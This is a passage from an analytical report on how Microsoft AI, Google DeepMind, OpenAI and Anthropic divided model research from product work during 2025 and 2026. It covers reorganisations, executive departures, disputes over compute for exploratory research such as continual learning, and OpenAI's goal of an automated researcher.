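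Suleyman's definition of superintelligence also doesn't fit what he proposes. He describes superintelligence as performance far beyond the human level at all tasks, but says that humanist superintelligence is not meant to beat all humans at all tasks. By his own account, much of what he proposes would be superhuman only at some tasks. The first application in his essay is an AI companion for everyone that helps with learning, daily chores and emotional support, which is hard to describe as a single domain.

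Limited autonomy may be the hardest part of the doctrine to keep. Suleyman told Axios that future performance gains will come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, and that Microsoft is pursuing it and should. He called the decision of when to let systems learn on their own "a difficult one to manage". Self-improvement doesn't strictly contradict limited autonomy, since a self-improving system could still have strict limits on what it does for users. But Microsoft is also working towards continual self-improvement, which the essay gives as the reason containment would never end.

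Microsoft would have to make sacrifices to follow the doctrine strictly. Suleyman told Albergotti that developers will have to give up some capability to keep people in control. For instance, he wants people to control models in language they understand, rather than in the columns of numbers that models use internally, which could rule out some promising designs. He also concedes in the essay that developers of less safe systems might move faster.

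Albergotti thinks Suleyman's concern about safety is genuine but points out that it suits Microsoft's customers, who would be happy with average intelligence if it were extremely reliable. This makes the doctrine somewhat more credible, since a company is more likely to keep a principle that helps it sell software. It also makes the doctrine harder to test, because Microsoft might well have built the cheap, specialised model with limited powers recommended in the essay for commercial reasons alone.

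### The March 2026 reorganisation

On 17 March 2026 Nadella combined the consumer and business versions of Copilot and put Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive, in charge of the product experience. Nadella and Suleyman announced the change in memos published as *Announcing Copilot leadership update*. Andreou had worked for Suleyman at MAI and now reports to Nadella, with a secondary reporting line to Suleyman. Suleyman kept responsibility for the models, and Ryan Roslansky, Perry Clarke and Charles Lamanna took charge of the office applications and the underlying Copilot platform.

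The change looks partly like a judgement on Copilot. GeekWire reported that the business version had 15 million paying users, about 3 per cent of the people on Microsoft's office platform. The consumer app had just over 6 million daily users in February, against 440 million for ChatGPT and 82 million for Google's Gemini, according to Sensor Tower figures in The Indian Express' *Microsoft shakes up Copilot teams, Mustafa Suleyman ‘freed up’ for superintelligence push*. Suleyman presented the change as his own plan, which he had been working on for some time, and wrote that it would let him focus all his energy on superintelligence. Both accounts could be true, since he and his chief executive might both have been glad for him to hand over a struggling product and concentrate on research.

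Nadella had also changed his mind about models, or at least his emphasis. He used to argue that they would become commodities, which would make it reasonable to buy them from the cheapest supplier. By March he considered progress on models critical to Microsoft's next decade. The Decoder suggests that this was partly because Microsoft depended on suppliers. Anthropic and others want their AI to take over more of the work inside other companies' programs, and Microsoft had built its new Copilot Cowork feature by adapting Anthropic's technology. Microsoft loses some control over a program like Excel if a supplier's model determines how work gets done in it.

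Microsoft's reporting lines separate the model team from the product groups, but the team's goals tie it to them quite closely. After the reorganisation, Suleyman, who heads the model team, no longer had to answer for Copilot's user numbers, which should have left him more time for slower work. But Nadella describes the team's job in fairly commercial terms. He wants models with "real product impact", by which he means better test results, a lower cost of serving customers, progress on what businesses need, and "the next set of research breakthroughs". He also counts AI models as one of the four parts of the Copilot system, and Suleyman sits on the leadership team that plans Copilot's products.

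### Suleyman and Farhadi

The same month, Microsoft hired Ali Farhadi, the chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit lab in Seattle known for releasing its models openly. Hannaneh Hajishirzi, who led work on Ai2's open language model OLMo, and Ranjay Krishna came with him. The Decoder links their departure to funding, since Ai2's main backer now prefers applied projects to expensive frontier model research. The superintelligence team could offer scientists who want to train large models the computing power that Ai2 was increasingly unlikely to pay for.

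Farhadi joined as a corporate vice president under Suleyman, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft’s latest AI hire frees Mustafa Suleyman to chase superintelligence*. By August, GeekWire was describing him as the head of the superintelligence team. Most likely, Farhadi runs the team, while Suleyman, as chief executive of MAI, answers to Nadella for the whole effort and represents it among the Copilot leaders. It's less clear how the two share technical decisions with Simonyan.

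Farhadi talks about the work differently from Suleyman. When GeekWire asked him about AGI, he replied, "I don't understand what that means." He thinks companies will now compete mainly on cost, reliability and specialisation, and less on building larger models that win benchmarks. His team has a long list of things it believes it should be doing, but he is postponing many of them so that the team can concentrate on building high-quality general and specialised models.

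One of the specialised projects is a healthcare model that Microsoft is developing with the Mayo Clinic, using the clinic's clinical data. The method, which Microsoft calls frontier tuning, customises a frontier model for one organisation using its data and ways of working, and keeps what the model learns out of models that other customers share. Executives also use the term "hill-climbing machine" for steady improvement within one field. This presumably involves testing a model on the field's tasks, training it on cases similar to those it fails, and testing it again.

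This fits the domain-specific part of Suleyman's doctrine, and the Mayo Clinic project is close to the medical superintelligence in his essay. But the same plan would make sense for a business-software company with no interest in superintelligence. The plan is also product-oriented development in the sense used here, because a customer is waiting for each model.

### What MAI has released

MAI introduced seven models, including its first reasoning model, at Microsoft's Build conference in 2026. In July, Microsoft began using its own models for some features that had run on OpenAI's or Anthropic's. *Microsoft replaces OpenAI, Anthropic models with its own AI in Excel, Outlook* (Sunil, 2026) lists Excel, Outlook and GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. According to *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026), Microsoft switches where its own model is cheaper or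 where rules on data location favour it. Microsoft was also testing its transcription model in Teams and rolling out its image model in Bing and PowerPoint.

Microsoft can save a lot by replacing partners' models for only some requests. Suppose that routine requests account for half of Copilot's spending on models, and that an MAI model can handle them at 40 per cent of the price. Moving them would cut the total bill by 30 per cent, even with partners' models still handling every difficult request. To do this well, Microsoft needs a way to tell routine requests from difficult ones. It now sells a model, Microsoft-Decision-1.1, that can choose a suitable language model for each task.

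A second batch of seven models followed on 17 November 2026. Microsoft made the comparisons below, which come from *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (Microsoft AI, 2026) and Gerke's *Frontalangriff auf OpenAI und Anthropic*.

| Model | Purpose | Microsoft's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2 | Complex programming | 98% of GPT-6.1 Sol's quality at about 40% of the price; 96% of Claude Opus 5.5's at 5% |
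| MAI Code 2 Flash | Simple fixes and explanations of code | Matches GPT-6 Luna at 65% of the price and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 20% |
| MAI Cyber 2 Flash | Finding and repairing security flaws | Beats GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark at under 2% of the cost per task |
| MAI Image 2.7 | Making and editing images | First in one ranking for editing, fourth for generation |

Gerke cautions that the programming results come from selected tests and may not apply to every task. Expressing a model's quality as a percentage of a rival's is also slightly misleading, because the few tasks on which the cheaper model falls behind may well be the hardest. Those tasks matter little for everyday office work but a great deal for reaching the frontier. Even so, this is a big improvement on August 2025, and a year remains in Suleyman's estimate of one to two years for frontier models.

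MAI's releases give some idea of the team's priorities. By November it had reached at least a second version of its models for transcription, voice, images, code and cybersecurity, while the general reasoning model on its website was still MAI-Thinking-1. This is weak evidence, since a large general model takes longer to train and the next one may be on its way. But it fits what Farhadi said in August. It also fits Nadella's earlier view of models well, because offering nearly the same quality as a rival for much less money is how companies usually compete in a commodity market.

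### AI Frontiers and John Langford's criticism

In early September 2026 Microsoft moved AI Frontiers, a group of about 50 people, from Microsoft Research to MAI. By November John Langford, one of its founding leaders, had left the company for reasons he gave in a blog post, *The End of AI Frontiers* (2026). Langford, a prominent machine learning researcher, had been at Microsoft Research since 2012. According to Mint, he coined the term "contextual bandits" for a technique that websites use to choose what to show each visitor, and was president of one of the field's main conferences.

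He and several colleagues had founded the group in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, because they thought the usual way of working at Microsoft Research was no longer adequate. In their view, a clever researcher working alone on one idea was likely to finish late and could not build a strong enough comparison model to show that the idea was worth pursuing. AI Frontiers therefore organised people into larger projects. Much of its work concerned agents, including Autogen, a system for coordinating several of them, and Fara, which operates a computer. In New York, Langford and others worked on training the models themselves. They developed Dion, a rule for updating a model's parameters during training, and the Full Bandwidth Transformer, a network design that reuses its own computation to get more out of a model of a given size.

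Langford accepts that there was a reasonable case for the move. Each organisation was ahead of the other in some areas, and he knew of at least four separate efforts to develop pipelines for building models, which duplicated a lot of engineering. AI Frontiers was also often badly short of computing power, and MAI is much larger. He blames the failure on the beliefs of the MAI leaders who came from Inflection, whose philosophy he calls "scaling, and aggressively not research". He says a lab that only scales puts most of its effort into obtaining and refining data, which is quite different from what his group did. He also writes that there was plenty of evidence that MAI did not want his group.

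He objects to this approach because of its cost. He agrees that bigger models predict better, and that a business can forecast the returns to scale much more easily than the returns to research. But he cites experiments at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, suggesting that a variant of the Full Bandwidth Transformer might match an ordinary model of twice its size. By the rule of thumb above, halving a model's size, N, with the same training text would halve the computation for training. It would also roughly halve the cost of each answer. The industry's investments are approaching a trillion dollars, so even a modest chance of such savings would be worth paying for.

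MAI's leaders describe their attitude to research very differently. Suleyman wrote in November 2025 that he wanted the team to be the best place in the world "to research and build AI", and Nadella asked for breakthroughs in his March memo. Microsoft has not publicly replied to Langford, but Mint reports that the AI Frontiers web page, last updated in mid-September, describes the group as part of MAI and still doing frontier research.

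The hiring from Ai2 is some evidence against Langford's description, since a division with no interest in research would have had little reason to recruit the scientist behind OLMo. The MAI-DxO paper is also research, although it concerns how to use models rather than how to train them. Langford mostly uses "research" to mean new objectives, training rules and network designs. Someone who spends a year finding out which data makes a model reason better would also call that research, and might object to his description.

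The timing also weakens his account a little. He says he could not get MAI to use his innovations or even consider them seriously, but he was there for at most about three months, while the division was preparing seven models for November. Few teams would change their network design that close to a release. He also had reason to be unhappy, since nobody had asked for his group's consent. But he writes that every other founding leader of AI Frontiers seems to have reached a similar conclusion, which makes a purely personal grievance less likely.

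MAI's releases fit a moderate version of his criticism better than the leaders' phrases about breakthroughs. MAI presents its models by price and test score, and Farhadi has said that much of what the team would like to do has to wait. The low prices don't settle the question, since they might come from new methods, careful data work or Microsoft's willingness to accept a thin margin. "Aggressively not research" is probably too strong, but MAI does seem to have little room for a new training method that won't help a model due in the next few months.

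This may be a reasonable choice for now. A company that is behind can gain a lot by repeating at larger scale what its rivals have already shown to work, and Microsoft could not do that until October 2025. The argument becomes weaker as MAI catches up, because there will be less left to copy. It is odd, though, that a division told to cut the cost of serving models shows so little interest in a design that might halve it. Perhaps MAI's researchers looked at the evidence and found it thin, or perhaps they did not have time to look.

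Langford considered returning to Microsoft Research but decided against it. He had failed to get his ideas into use from inside MAI and thought he would have even less chance from Microsoft Research. He also feared another involuntary transfer. He had understood that good work at the lab would lead to good things, but in his view AI Frontiers had done good work and lost its place there anyway. Microsoft Research still exists as a separate lab, but it could not keep the group whose work was closest to MAI's.

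## How do Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic divide it?

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each organise their work around one main family of models, and they differ mostly in who manages the products. Google has moved its chatbot app into the lab that trains Gemini. OpenAI has separate executives for research and products, although by August 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, was running the company day to day. Anthropic also puts different people in charge of training and products, and has a small group called Labs that tries out product ideas.

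At Google and OpenAI, how closely a researcher's work relates to the main language model seems to matter more than whether it is research or product work. Both companies have moved people towards work on that model, and OpenAI has closed both commercial products and research projects that had little to do with it.

### Why Google merged Brain and DeepMind

Before 2023, two Google groups were duplicating work, much as John Langford later complained was happening at Microsoft. Google Brain, part of Google Research in California, was building the PaLM language models, while DeepMind in London had its own effort under Oriol Vinyals. Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, was steering the work at Brain. In The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, a 2026 interview, he recalls writing a half-page memo in which he called it silly to split Google's efforts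 and computing power this way.

Pooling computing power may have helped less than ending duplicated work and bringing ideas together. If a lab doubles its training computation and spreads the increase evenly over model size and text, each can be about 1.4 (√2) times larger. That is useful, but two teams building similar models also have to clean the same kinds of data, write the same kinds of software and discover many of the same mistakes. Dean also thought that Google had divided its best ideas between groups that weren't really collaborating.

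In the same interview, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has been at DeepMind since its early days, said that AI research was more academic ten years earlier, and that exploration mattered more than how a lab organised its teams. He said a model like Gemini needs many researchers to solve connected problems together, which he called a focused operation.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis announced the merger in an April 2023 message to staff, *Google DeepMind*. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined lab, responsible for Google's most capable general models. Jeff Dean became chief scientist of both Google DeepMind and Google Research, reporting to Pichai. Dean's first project was a series of models that could handle several kinds of data, which became Gemini.

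The new lab was responsible for products from its first day. Hassabis told staff in a published message that they would create "the next generation of AI breakthroughs and products" for Google and its parent company, Alphabet (Google DeepMind, 2023). This was a change for DeepMind's scientists, who had joined a lab known for choosing grand scientific problems, although few of them would have seen the full effect in 2023.

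### What stayed in Google Research

Google Research lost Brain but kept many other areas, including algorithms, privacy, quantum computing, health and climate. It now reported to James Manyika, who also ran Google's technology and society teams. Some of its staff were still building large models, so for about a year Google still had some of the duplication that the merger was supposed to end.

In April 2024, Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that all the teams building models would move into Google DeepMind. The move would concentrate "compute-intensive model building in one place" and give product divisions a single source of models. Google Research kept computing systems, foundational machine learning and algorithms, and applied science and society. Yossi Matias became its dedicated leader, under Manyika.

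Google Research is therefore the part of the company whose official job comes closest to foundational research in the sense used here. But the 2024 change probably limits which questions its staff can pursue. A scientist there who invents a learning method presumably has to persuade someone at Google DeepMind to try it on a model the size of Gemini, as FAIR's researchers do with TBD Lab. This matters much less for people working on quantum computers or climate forecasts, who don't need to test their ideas in Gemini's next training run.

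### The Gemini app joins the lab

In October 2024 Google moved the team behind the Gemini app, then led by Sissie Hsiao, into Google DeepMind. Pichai (2024), in *The AI opportunity*, said the move would give the lab faster feedback on how people used its models, bring new models to the app sooner, and make post-training more efficient.

Suppose many users complain that Gemini forgets an instruction halfway through a long conversation. If the app team and the post-training team are in separate divisions, the app team has to report the fault, argue for its importance and wait for a new model. If they share a manager, they can turn the complaint into tests and training examples within days. In the 2026 interview, Dean compared this to Search, where Google had learned for years from users' behavior. Kavukcuoglu went further, arguing that a lab can't advance the frontier without putting its research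 into products, because that work includes finding out which abilities people need.

The lab still owns only a small part of Google's product range. Search, advertising, maps and shopping stayed in a division that Nick Fox took over in October 2024. The teams building assistants for phones and home devices went to the hardware division. So Google DeepMind runs its own app and also supplies models to several large businesses with separate managers.

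User feedback is a limited guide to research because it comes from people using the existing product. This seems to have been a problem for Google with coding. An engineer at the lab told Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, that Google failed to give coding enough priority in the summer of 2025 because it was preoccupied with protecting search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Hundreds of millions of people were chatting with Gemini, but few were using it for coding, so their feedback would not have shown the lab how important coding agents were about to become.

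The same account suggests that the reporting lines had only a limited effect. Worries about Search influenced what the lab worked on, even though Search was outside it. Search earns so much of Google's money that its managers hardly need formal authority over researchers to get their attention.

Google has since partly caught up. It released four new Gemini versions in the months before December 2026, and one of them, Neon, had the most daily users on both the Gemini app and Google's coding platform, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). Having research and products in one organization did not prevent the mistake over coding, but it may have helped Google correct it once managers noticed.

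### Who leads Google DeepMind now

Kavukcuoglu has led Google DeepMind since August 2026 as a senior vice president. News reports call him its chief, but Google did not appoint a new chief executive of the lab. He reports to Pichai and remains Google's chief AI architect. Hassabis became chair of the lab and chief scientist of Alphabet, and he still runs Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company.

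The change was partly a formality. *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* says that Kavukcuoglu had already been running the lab day to day. When Hassabis left the post, he told staff in a message that he and Pichai published in August that the Gemini models had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues "for a while". Google's profile *Koray Kavukcuoglu*, from before the promotion, says his job already covered both developing the models and integrating them into products.

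Three engineers at the lab told Nolan that the loss of the chief executive post meant Google was absorbing the lab, and that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, where Kavukcuoglu works. One called it a small step in a trend already under way. A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting and said the lab would keep its separate leadership and research autonomy.

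Both sides have a point. Google DeepMind still has its own management, and much of it remains in London. But Kavukcuoglu had worked under Hassabis as the lab's chief technology officer, so there is now one less layer of management between the person responsible for Gemini and Google's chief executive. As a founder and Nobel laureate, Hassabis also had the standing to defend a slow project, and he now only advises on models and research. Whether this matters depends on how often he used that standing, which is hard to know from outside. One of Nolan's sources complained of never having seen him walk around the Gemini area of the office.

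Google co-founder Sergey Brin also has influence outside the reporting lines. He works with researchers in Mountain View, and Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that this had added focus, according to Mint. Staff who spoke to Nolan described Brin as very hands-on. His position is a little like Mark Zuckerberg's at Meta, although Brin doesn't run Google.

It's less clear who now makes the main technical decisions about Gemini's training runs. The 2026 interview presented Dean, Kavukcuoglu, Vinyals and Noam Shazeer as Gemini's leaders. Within about three months, Shazeer had gone to OpenAI and Dean had left to start an independent company for discoveries in machine learning, science and engineering. Kavukcuoglu has overall responsibility, but he also manages an app and a research programme, so he can't settle every question about data and network design himself.

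Google is a founding investor in Dean's company and plans to collaborate with it on systems for machine learning. This gives Google some access to exploratory work that its own managers won't have to defend against competing work on the next Gemini. But in Dean, Google has lost one of the people best able to protect such work internally.

### Google DeepMind's science groups

DeepMind became famous for large teams that spent years on a single scientific problem. The best known of these teams built AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. By the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind had broken up the team. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that most of the original authors had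 moved to other projects and nearly a quarter of those who had worked full-time at the lab had left the company.

Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's AI for Science group, said that its strategy for nine years had been to give every project a concrete goal, or "grand challenge", and that this had "evolved". The group now also builds systems on Gemini that help scientists with many kinds of problems and might eventually do parts of the research on their own.

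Breaking up a team that has finished its job isn't a bad sign on its own. Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, notes that AlphaFold had largely solved the problem it was built for and researchers elsewhere were already continuing the work. Some AlphaFold researchers moved to enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics, all still long-term scientific projects with no obvious use in a chatbot. Others went to Isomorphic Labs.

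Jumper's own move is better evidence of a change in priorities. Early in 2026, he and Jonas Adler, another AlphaFold researcher, joined Code Strike, an internal team Google had assembled to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic at programming. We don't know whether Jumper volunteered, and he may well have found the work interesting, but the move shows that Google's long-term science groups could lose researchers to a product problem. Jumper and Adler then decided to leave for Anthropic, as did their colleague Alexander Pritzel.

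The change in strategy also makes the science groups depend more on Gemini. AlphaFold was a specialised system, so its team could work for years regardless of how good Google's language models were. An assistant for scientists that runs on Gemini improves when Gemini does. This could be good for science, since one improvement helps every field, but it also gives the groups a strong reason to spend their time on what the main model can already nearly do.

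Hassabis told CMSWire that Google doesn't have to choose between larger versions of current methods and "blue sky" ideas for new network designs, because it has enough strong researchers to pursue both "with maximum force". Google certainly has the resources to do more of both than nearly any other company. But chips used for one can't be used for the other at the same time, and the same is more or less true of researchers such as Jumper.

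### OpenAI's research organisation and its product business

OpenAI started as a research lab and released ChatGPT in 2022 as a research preview. It has since become a large consumer company with a research lab inside it. In March 2025, OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025) announced Mark Chen as chief research officer, responsible for progress in both capability and safety. Jakub Pachocki is chief scientist. Fidji Simo, who had run the grocery delivery company Instacart, took charge of applications later that year. Research and products then had separate heads, and both sides reported to Sam Altman, the chief executive.

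The research side has changed less since then than the product side. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Chen put OpenAI's safety teams under Mia Glaese, one of his research executives. Chen and Pachocki were presumably responsible for the main training runs throughout, though it isn't public how they divide the decisions or which of them has final authority.

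On the product side, Brockman's job expanded several times in a year. In January, Palazzolo and Muppidi (2026), in *OpenAI*, described him as reporting to Altman and spending most of his time writing code, at a company of roughly 4,000 people. He began overseeing products temporarily when Simo went on medical leave that spring. In May, OpenAI made the role official and combined ChatGPT, the programming agent Codex, and the service that lets outside developers use its models.

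According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI looks to bring ChatGPT, Codex under one product team* (2026), Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, took over the core product and platform, and Ashley Alexander took over consumer products. Nick Turley, who had long run ChatGPT, moved to business products. The choice of Sottiaux suggests that OpenAI expected Codex, and agents in general, to matter more to its future than ChatGPT's chat interface.

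In July Simo gave up her full-time post for health reasons and became a part-time adviser, according to Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga de ejecutivos* (2026). PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026) reported that Brockman would oversee the ChatGPT business. Two senior commercial executives announced their departures in August. By then Brockman ran day-to-day operations, though Altman was still chief executive, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, summarising an article in The Verge.

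Brockman was already in charge of building OpenAI's data centres when he took over products, and he kept that work. He was therefore responsible for both the products and much of the supply of computing power, which researchers also need. This makes the research organisation less separate from the product business than having two department heads would suggest, though Brockman may well be a good person to balance their needs, as a co-founder who was writing code himself a few months earlier.

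### What OpenAI closed

OpenAI's changes in 2026 came after Altman declared a "code red" in December 2025 over the need to improve ChatGPT. By then, Google's Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's models on independent tests. Mint's *OpenAI gives Greg Brockman more control in massive shake-up* reports that Simo later told staff the company could not let itself be "distracted by side quests".

The side quests included research and products. In his memo, Altman told teams to pause or shelve advertising experiments, shopping agents and a personal assistant called Pulse, all commercial. In March 2026 OpenAI shut Sora, its video generator, along with related products. In April it absorbed OpenAI for Science, its group for scientific research and tools, into other research teams. It also halted a checkout feature and an adult mode for ChatGPT.

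OpenAI seems to have prioritized its main language models, and the few products that depend on them most directly, over nearly everything else. This doesn't look like simply moving money from research to products, because Sora, a consumer app with a research team behind it, lost out both as a product and as research.

Bill Peebles, who led Sora, left OpenAI in April. He wrote in a note to his team that "cultivating entropy is the only way for a research lab to thrive long-term". By entropy he presumably meant some disorder, with people trying things that don't fit the company's plan. Kevin Weil, the head of OpenAI for Science, left the same day, but his public message was warmer and contained no such warning. A few days earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery (The Indian Express, *OpenAI sees executive departures amid enterprise pivot, pullback from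 ‘side quests’*, 2026), so its scientific work had not stopped, although it no longer had its own division.

### The dispute over exploratory research

Ten current and former employees told the Financial Times that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. The Irish Times carried the investigation in February 2026 as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026).

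Researchers there must apply to top executives for computing "credits" before starting a project. Several people close to the company said researchers who did not work on language models often had their requests refused or received too few credits to show whether an idea worked. A person familiar with the research said getting anything done outside the central teams had become "increasingly political".

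A partial grant of computation can be nearly as bad as a refusal. Suppose a researcher wants to test a new network design at three sizes, which need 1, 10 and 100 units of computation. Only the largest test would persuade her colleagues. If she gets 50 units, she can run the two smaller tests several times but can't run the largest. An executive could still believe that the company had supported nearly half of her project.

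Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, was the most senior of those who left over the change. He wanted to pursue continual learning, in which a model keeps learning new information without forgetting what it already knows. This is hard because training a finished model on new material tends to damage some of its older abilities. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Senior Talent Exodus as Focus Shifts Sharply Toward ChatGPT*, people close to him said executives repeatedly denied his requests for more computing power and he ended up in a standoff with Pachocki. Pachocki thought the existing language-model design was more promising.

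So the argument was at least partly scientific. A chief scientist with no product to sell might also have refused to use scarce chips for continual learning while language models were still improving quickly, and OpenAI's progress since then somewhat supports Pachocki's judgement. But a company under less commercial pressure could have backed its main method and still paid for a serious test of Tworek's. When Tworek later said that OpenAI had become too commercial for such research, he seems to have meant mainly that it did not fund a second approach alongside its main one.

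The other two departures in the Financial Times report fit this account less well. Tom Cunningham was an economist, and Andrea Vallone led research on how models should behave. People familiar with Vallone's exit said that OpenAI had given her the "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who became emotionally attached to ChatGPT. That complaint is serious, but it concerns a consumer business rather than room for new methods in machine learning.

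Chen rejected this description, saying that long-term, foundational research still accounted for most of OpenAI's computing power and investment, with "hundreds of bottom-up projects" on questions beyond any single product. He and the employees could both be right if they define foundational research differently. Chen could reasonably count a project on how language models learn to reason as foundational, because it may serve every future model without belonging to a particular product. Someone working on video, or on an alternative to language models, would see the same project as more resources for ChatGPT.

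Chen's figure is therefore hard to use without a list of what it includes. The complaints aren't conclusive either, since researchers whose requests were denied are more likely to talk to reporters than those whose requests were granted. But the closures in March and April make the employees' account more believable. The employees had said in February that the teams behind Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected, and OpenAI shut down Sora within about two months.

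### An automated researcher as the long-term project

In his reply, Chen also said that OpenAI's main long-term goal was an automated researcher, an AI system that could take a research question, decide which experiments to run, write the code, interpret the results and choose what to do next. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached an intermediate goal, an automated research "intern", and was still aiming for the full researcher by March 2028.

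OpenAI's goal of building an automated researcher helps explain how it can cut so many projects and still describe itself as committed to long-term research. Such a researcher needs the same abilities as a good programming agent, such as writing code, using tools and following a plan for hours or days, so work that improves Codex also advances that goal. A better model for the research staff can also soon become a better product. OpenAI therefore sees concentrating on its main models as its long-term plan.

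A good argument for this is that, if OpenAI succeeds, it could use thousands of automated researchers to explore continual learning and many other ideas it set aside in 2025 and 2026, so a two-year delay would matter little. But their experiments would still need computing power, and executives would still have to decide which ones to fund, so an automated researcher that proposes an alternative to language models could get the same answer as Tworek.

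The plan also relies heavily on one method. If language models lack something a researcher needs, such as the ability to keep learning from their own failures, OpenAI might have to reopen the line of work Tworek wanted to pursue. The results of 2026 make this less of a worry than when he left, since AI systems now produce new mathematics and do a growing share of the labs' own research.

### Anthropic: training, product engineering and Labs

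Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They included Dario Amodei, its chief executive, who had run research at OpenAI, and his sister Daniela Amodei, its president. Anthropic had no older research lab to merge and no search business to protect. Nearly everything it sells is access to Claude, and much of its business comes from companies and programmers.

This probably makes some arguments between research and product staff easier to settle. Micah Hill-Smith of the testing company Artificial Analysis told Nolan that having the best models is close to a matter of survival for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Google could do very well from its chips, cloud business and apps even with a weaker model. At Anthropic, a product manager and a researcher should usually agree that the next Claude matters most, but they may still disagree about work that would not help Claude for several years.

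Anthropic separated the design of its models from most of its engineering in October 2025. Rahul Patil joined from the payments company Stripe as chief technology officer, responsible for computing infrastructure, the systems that serve Claude to customers, and product engineering. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the previous chief technology officer, became chief architect and focused on pre-training and large-scale training. Both reported to Daniela Amodei. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, is chief science officer.

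Patil's role shows why product engineering at such a company needs its own management. An excellent model may still be too slow or expensive to offer to millions of people when the training team finishes it. Someone then has to divide it efficiently among thousands of chips, keep it running when demand jumps, and build the software that lets it edit a customer's files safely. Solving these problems is part of product development, even when it takes months of research.

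In January 2026 Anthropic also reorganised its product teams. Mike Krieger, who had been chief product officer since 2024, moved to Labs to build experimental products with Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's co-founders. Ami Vora took over the main product organisation, working with Patil. Some of these arrangements may have changed since.

Labs is for ideas that are too uncertain for a normal product team. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is the best example of how this can work. Boris Cherny, an engineer, built an early version in 2024 that let Claude read files and run commands from a programmer's terminal. His colleagues started using it for their own work, Anthropic released it as a preview in February 2025, and it became one of the company's most important products. Cowork followed in January 2026. Nolan describes it as a tool for people who don't program, built on the same technology.

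An experiment like this needs only a few people and an existing model, so little is lost if it fails. A tool that almost works can also help researchers see which ability the next model needs. In turn, a prototype that fails with one version of Claude may work with the next, and a small team that has kept it can notice this early.

But Labs projects are attempts to find products, even though they may have no release date. Foundational research in the sense used here, such as work on a new learning method or network design, would not belong there. The name could easily mislead someone who expected a smaller version of FAIR or Microsoft Research.

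Anthropic's best-known research not tied to a product release is about understanding and controlling models. It has teams that study what happens inside neural networks, how to make models behave as intended, and how AI affects society. It's less clear how many people there explore alternatives to the current way of building Claude. Companies seldom publicize such work because a new method could give them an advantage, so the lack of public detail doesn't show that Anthropic neglects it.

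The arrival of Jumper, Adler and Pritzel may give Anthropic a stronger group in the natural sciences. Anthropic had already launched Claude Science, for biology and drug discovery, earlier in 2026, according to The Decoder. The three could spend years on a problem like protein folding, or they could make Claude more useful to biologists, which would be closer to what Google DeepMind's science groups now do. Their move doesn't prove that Anthropic offers more freedom, because Google DeepMind staff told Nolan that many researchers were moving to labs that hadn't yet gone public, hoping to become very rich when those labs did.

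### The three companies compared

If research staff wanted a month of computing time to test a new design and product staff wanted a cheaper version of the current model, the companies would settle the disagreement at different levels. At Google DeepMind, both groups work under Kavukcuoglu, so he can decide alone unless the product staff come from Search. At OpenAI, Chen and the product heads would take it to Brockman or Altman. At Anthropic, it would probably reach one of the Amodeis. A single manager can decide faster, but a research head who ranks equally with the product head has a better chance of getting the case for waiting heard.

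| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main units | Gemini development, frontier research, science groups, Gemini app and developer teams | Research organisation; combined product group; infrastructure | Research and training; product and infrastructure engineering; Labs |
| Who is in charge | Koray Kavukcuoglu, reporting to Sundar Pichai | Sam Altman, with Greg Brockman running daily operations | Dario Amodei, with Daniela Amodei as president |
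| Main training runs | Under Kavukcuoglu; two of Gemini's leaders left in 2026 | Under Mark Chen and Jakub Pachocki | Sam McCandlish, as chief architect from October 2025 |
| Products | The lab has the Gemini app; other divisions have Search, advertising and devices | Under Brockman since spring 2026 | Ami Vora and Rahul Patil from January 2026; Labs for experiments |
| Research without a release date | Some frontier research and science projects; much of Google Research, which is a separate unit | Projects inside the research organisation, including work towards an automated researcher | Mostly visible in work on understanding and controlling models |

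The last row is the least certain. Google has described what Google Research is for, but not how much of Gemini's computing power Kavukcuoglu sets aside for ideas that may fail. Chen has claimed that most of OpenAI's computing power goes to foundational research, but gave no breakdown that would let anyone check the claim. For Anthropic, even a rough division between work on the next Claude and work on what might replace it would be more informative than the job titles.

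## What do Amazon, xAI and the large Chinese companies do differently?

Amazon, xAI, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have each moved most of their model-building into one group, as Google did. They differ mainly in who runs that group and what other work is connected to it. At Amazon, one executive oversees both the model researchers and the chip designers. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now belongs to the rocket maker SpaceX, which rents computing power to xAI's rivals. In China, ByteDance has a long-term research programme inside its model group, Alibaba's chief executive manages the models himself, and Tencent lets the team behind its messaging app, WeChat, train a separate model.

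### Amazon: models and chips under one executive

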